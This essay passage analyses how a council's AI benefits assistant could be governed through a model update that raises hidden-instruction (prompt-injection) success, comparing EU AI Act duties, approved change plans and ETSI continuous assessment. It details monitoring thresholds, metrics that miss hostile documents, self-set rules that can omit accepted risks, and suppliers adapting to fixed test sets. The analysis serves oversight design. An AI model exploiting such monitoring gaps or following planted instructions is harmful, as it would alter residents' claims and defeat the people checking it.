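Suppose the AI company sends the council a new model that is better at reading photographed documents, so the share of rents it misreads falls from 4% to 2%. The new model also follows instructions more readily, so hidden instructions now succeed 4% of the time instead of 1%. In its notice to the council, the company mentions only the improvement in reading.

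Suppose the council is in an EU country and the AI Act's postponed duties already apply. The council put the assistant together and runs it under its own name, so it is probably the provider and has to decide whether somebody else's change to the model is a substantial modification of its own system. The Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. If the council read only the notice, it would reasonably conclude that the change is an improvement and carry on. If it reran its attacks and saw the 4%, it would have a strong reason to do a new assessment, but for a benefits system it would do that assessment itself. Outsiders might not see either decision.

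Suppose a benefits regulator worked like the FDA and had approved a plan for changes along with the original assistant. The plan allows a new model from the same supplier if, on documents the council hasn't used before, it gets no more than 4% of rents wrong and no more than 1% of hidden instructions succeed. The new model passes the first test but fails the second, so the council can't install it without fresh approval.

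That is the safest of the three answers, but the council can give it only if the old model is still available. ETSI recommends that developers help operators with model changes, for example through early access and "versioned APIs", which let a customer stay on a chosen version. Because this is only a recommendation, a conforming supplier could switch off the old model next month. The council would then have to limit what the new model can do, ask for a new approval or stop using the assistant.

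Under TS 104 008, installing the model would trigger a round of checks. If the council had set a 1% limit on the share of hidden instructions that succeed and tested 300 documents, it would expect about 12 of the instructions to succeed. The assistant would almost certainly fail, and the council would know within hours. But if it ran the checks only after the model went live, residents' claims would be exposed during those hours. If the council had set limits only for misread rents and leaked personal details, the report would show an improvement and omit the hidden-instruction failures.

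So the same update could lead to no action, a refusal to install it, or an alarm shortly after installation. The rules about hidden instructions matter more here than the choice of scheme, because the plan and the continuous checks both catch the problem if those rules limit successful attacks, but not otherwise.

### What continuous assessment costs

Supporters make a strong case for checking AI systems continuously. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and Fraunhofer FOKUS says its method eliminates the gaps between audits. Their support is not independent, since Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, chairs the ETSI working group that shaped the specification. But the GPT-4o episode supports their case to some extent, because a yearly audit would miss an update that lasted less than a week.

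The same episode also supports the main objection. OpenAI tested the update, and the measurements looked good. An automatic system using those measurements would have passed the model, with no way to account for the concerns of testers who thought something felt off. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when the numbers look good. Under TS 104 008, the organisation issues a conformity status when the results match the values it set beforehand, and it would have to add human judgement separately.

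ETSI's other worked example shows how a metric can react to the wrong thing. It tests a sales forecasting model with the population stability index, which measures how far current inputs differ from the training data. For each category of input, the software subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the results for all categories. In the example, a total above 0.20 is a failure.

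Suppose photographs made up 10% of the council's uploads when it launched the assistant and now make up 30%, with ordinary files making up the rest. The index is:

(0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3/0.1) + (0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.27

This would set off the alarm, and the council might well want to check how the model handles photographs taken on residents' phones. But if the share of hostile documents rose fivefold, from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000, the index would be only about 0.006, even if software could recognise every one of them. That is too low to set off the alarm.

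Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the council tests 300 new hostile documents every week and fails the assistant if more than three succeed, which corresponds to its 1% limit. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the assistant will still fail by chance in about 6.5% of weeks, or about three times a year. Staff who have investigated two false alarms may respond more slowly to the third. The council could require two bad weeks in a row before it acts, but a real problem would then last at least a week longer. Weekly testing would also require 15,600 new hostile documents a year, because suppliers can adapt to a set that never changes.

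Access to evidence is also a problem. The evidence that ETSI lists for the development stage includes model weights, samples of training data and source code, which an AI company won't hand to a council. ETSI therefore lets suppliers assess themselves and pass on the results through a software interface, so that the council's report can include the AI company's status automatically. This protects the company's secrets, but part of the council's "continuous evidence" could then be the supplier's weekly assessment of itself. The council would also have to share some of the assistant's answers with any certification body that checks them independently, and those answers may contain residents' payslips and family circumstances.

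The organisation under assessment also writes most of the rules. It defines the scope, picks the metrics and sets the thresholds, though an outside assessor, if there is one, is supposed to verify or accept them. Any risk the organisation decides to accept "is not part of the assessment". A council that accepted the risk of hidden instructions could therefore have a living certificate that never mentioned them. An outside assessor might object, but in a self-assessment nobody would.

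Small organisations may not be able to use the method. ETSI requires continuous monitoring infrastructure, a thorough understanding of how the system works, and people who can turn legal requirements into metrics. A council with two engineers lacks these resources. It could pay a specialist or rely on its supplier, but relying on the supplier would remove much of the independence that made the evidence valuable.

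The least settled question is what happens when a system fails a test after certification. ETSI makes the AI provider liable for supplying honest evidence and the certification body liable for applying the rules correctly. It also wants each system to have a named owner with authority to deal with risks. These rules still leave a lot open if, for example, the council's weekly test fails on a Friday evening. If the council turned the assistant off, claims would pile up over the weekend. The AI company could bring back the old model, but its other customers may prefer the new one. The certification body could revoke the certificate, but that alone would not protect anyone.

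In the sales-forecasting example, the company detects the failure on 7 August and plans to correct it by 15 August. ETSI doesn't specify whether the forecasts stop in the meantime. Eight days of bad forecasts might leave a shop with too many umbrellas. If the council also took eight days to correct a failure, and received ten hostile documents a day of which 4% worked, about three claims would be altered.

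The council could settle most of this beforehand in its contract and its software. If the assistant failed a test, the software could automatically remove its permission to change records but still let it answer questions. Caseworkers would enter changes by hand until a named manager had looked at the results. A false alarm would then only slow the council's work for a morning, so the council could set a strict limit.
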